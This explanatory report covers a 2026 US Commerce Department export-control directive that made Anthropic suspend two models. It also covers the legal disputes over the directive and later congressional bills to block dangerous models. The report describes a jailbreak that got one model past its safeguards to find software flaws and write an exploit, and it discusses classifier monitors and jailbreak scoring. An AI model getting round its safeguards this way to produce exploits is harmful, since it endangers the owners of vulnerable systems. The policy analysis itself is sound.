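On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. Anthropic shut both down for everyone that evening. Commerce eased the restriction two weeks later and lifted it on June 30. By December, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would give the government legal power to block models.

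### The letter of June 12

Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The company offered Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards that blocked most work on software attacks. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic considered the underlying model the best in the world at finding and exploiting software flaws, and only Fable 5's safeguards limited the public's access to those abilities.

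Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Bloomberg, which saw a copy, described the terms in a story that News Times reprinted as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, or face civil and criminal penalties. The restriction applied to everyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick did not explain why it was necessary. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), says the company had about 90 minutes to comply.

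Americans could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said the company was removing access for all users and keeping its other models available. The research firm Gartner, cited in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, said no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

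### How export law can stop a release at home

Export controls require a company to get permission before it sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. The "deemed export" rule also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. For example, showing a controlled chip design to a French engineer in Texas counts as exporting it to France.

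Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once, with no public proposal or comment period. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). If a company serves a model over the internet and can't tell which users are foreign, it can comply with a ban on foreign access only by cutting off all users.

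The letter cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to control access by foreigners of every nationality.

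It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export, since the weights never leave the company's computers. BIS said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote access and so suggests that they did not already cover it.

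Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best answer, which is that foreign laboratories can distil a model from its replies, so access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. But the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed export rule, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a chatbot one.

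Rozenshtein offers the government a narrower argument. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a working exploit written by the model might itself be controlled. This would justify blocking such answers, but would justify blocking every answer only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous ones. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought Lutnick's letter was "so badly drafted" that it might not restrict chatbot access at all.

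Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the directive. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed most of the harm the company alleged.

### The security case and Anthropic's answer

The government acted after it learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and belongs to Project Glasswing. The researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House, according to the *Wall Street Journal*.

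Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, declined at a House hearing in July to confirm or deny that report. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had evaluated the risks of spreading the model, and that CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, was responsible for such assessments.

The administration reasonably feared that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards with prompts. Restricting Mythos 5 to trusted partners would then have little point, because a foreign intelligence service could get the same abilities with an ordinary customer account. Mayer Brown, though sceptical of the legal theory, accepted that the concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis.

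Officials also said they had tried milder measures first. According to Sacks, as summarised by Rozenshtein, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks said Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an unnamed official who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic had made the same argument for Project Glasswing in April.

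Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. It said on June 12 that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique was essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. After reviewing Amazon's report for two weeks, it said that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. If that is right, shutting down Fable 5 did not deprive China of anything it couldn't already get elsewhere.

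Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Kessler, who could have answered it, referred to the government's assessments without describing them. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The finding could still have worried a cautious official. Anthropic itself expects someone eventually to find a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of attacks, and the Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards, even if only to something minor. Anthropic's strongest argument was that every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps, so a government that recalled one model for such a gap would have to recall them all. The public evidence supports asking for a repair, but not a worldwide shutdown.

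### How Commerce lifted the controls

Lutnick eased the restriction on June 26, after daily talks, but Fable 5 stayed blocked. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex to his second letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mayer Brown reports that Lutnick also exempted the foreign employees of Anthropic and of those organisations. Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

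The version with fewer safeguards came back first. That makes sense if officials cared mainly about who could use the model, since they could vet a list of power companies and banks but not the general public. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the requirements if circumstances changed.

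On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" contrasted with the administration's denial four weeks earlier that it was conducting oversight of new models.

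Anthropic also committed to give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign staff and computing power to help the government test them. It said it would notify officials of serious jailbreaks and join the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws. The company presented these commitments partly as a continuation of existing work, and it isn't clear which of them, if any, Commerce required in return for lifting the controls. Lutnick did mention a commitment to work on "protocols and standards" in his June 26 letter, when explaining why he was easing the controls.

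The dispute had been harder to settle because there was no agreed way to judge how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored close to zero on the first criterion.

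### Licensing under another name

Critics said the administration had just created a licensing system. Transformer called it the worst version of one, because officials acted after the release and without an agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous. The order's clause against licensing did not prevent this, because the Commerce Department relied on other laws.

Commerce restricted only Anthropic, for 18 days, and required no other company to apply for anything. But on June 26 OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, cites an Axios report of July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI had received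 only a request, but Commerce had just restricted Anthropic, which had reportedly turned one down.

Kessler supplied the best evidence for the critics. Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked him in July how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if its developer did not follow the path set out in the June order. Under that threat, companies could decline to take part in the voluntary framework only by risking a shutdown.

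The lack of a published standard bothered members of both parties. On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same abilities, what would persuade him to lift the restriction, and whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 law. Kessler later said that no interagency review had taken place and that an "is informed" letter did not require one. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS use existing law to publish technical criteria, in a category it keeps for newly controlled technologies, so that every developer could see what concerned the government.

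Without criteria, outsiders couldn't tell how much the government's quarrel with Anthropic influenced the decision. Hegseth celebrated the directive as proof that he had been right to throw the company out of the Pentagon. The treatment of GPT-5.6 suggests that officials were worried about the technology as well as about Anthropic.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed the danger of relying too much on certain models. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, called the directive "baffling" because the administration was loosening controls on chip sales to China while cutting off close allies, some of which were using Mythos to look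 for flaws in critical systems.

A week earlier, Trump's national security memorandum of June 5 had addressed the same fear by telling agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system the American military depended on. Just Security points out that Washington then made Anthropic disable AI systems that American allies depended on.

The damage to trust may be limited in practice. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some uses, especially open models, which nobody can switch off remotely. But he said that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider.

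### The directive as a kill switch

Rozenshtein called the result a "global kill switch", and the comparison is mostly fair. Two months after Trump told Bartiromo that there should be a kill switch, the Commerce Department compelled Anthropic to turn off its own models within hours.

The directive worked so completely partly by accident. A company that checked its customers' nationality could have cut off foreigners and kept serving Americans, so the same directive might have much less effect in the United States on a developer with better identity checks. The directive also left the weights on Anthropic's servers and did not forbid the company's American employees to use the models. Export rules generally exempt software that its maker has already published widely, so they do little to restrict an open model after its release.

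Anthropic controlled Fable 5 throughout, and officials were worried about the people who might use it. A licence requirement has an advantage over a simple off-switch in addressing that concern, because the government can restore access group by group, as it did with Mythos 5. However, the AI Kill Switch Act would require a risk of catastrophic harm and consultation with two other officials, whereas Lutnick's letter gave no reasons and, according to Kessler, needed no sign-off from other departments.

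### The three bills in Congress

Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block models. Two days before the letter, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing and a power to stop releases that present unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. In August, several Democratic senators wrote in a letter that a rigorous and predictable process "requires a statutory framework" (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

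Congress was slow to act on binding powers. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and a president still opposed to regulation. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that no AI bill had a date for a vote. By December 4 there were three serious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared. None is law. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

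The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the first version on July 23. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked order, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It would have let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a model, even one used only inside a company, and would have barred states from passing new laws on the same subjects, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains. Trahan has since revised the bill and dropped the limit on the states. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though the two are still talking. The bill relies on independent organisations to check the models and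 sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers would have less guidance about what might lead to a block.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, goes further in the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would again do the checking. Hashim and colleagues describe this as in effect a formal version of what the administration already does. Under such a law, Anthropic would have needed permission to release Fable 5 on June 9, but it would have known that in advance.

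The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require human oversight of their development, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

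Under the June framework, a company decides whether to submit a model for testing and what to do if the tests go badly. All three bills would stop the company from deciding how to respond to bad results, at least in dangerous cases. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would also stop it from deciding whether to submit a model. The SAFE AI Act would also cover models kept for internal use, which the framework largely does not.

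The administration has kept to voluntary measures. On December 3 the heads of its AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for the September accord, which Semafor called "nonbinding" (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The six companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31 and meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

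Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in January will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress, which Democrats will control, and Trump could veto any bill that passes. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately. If Congress passed the draft in early 2027, regular testing would not start until the second half of 2028.
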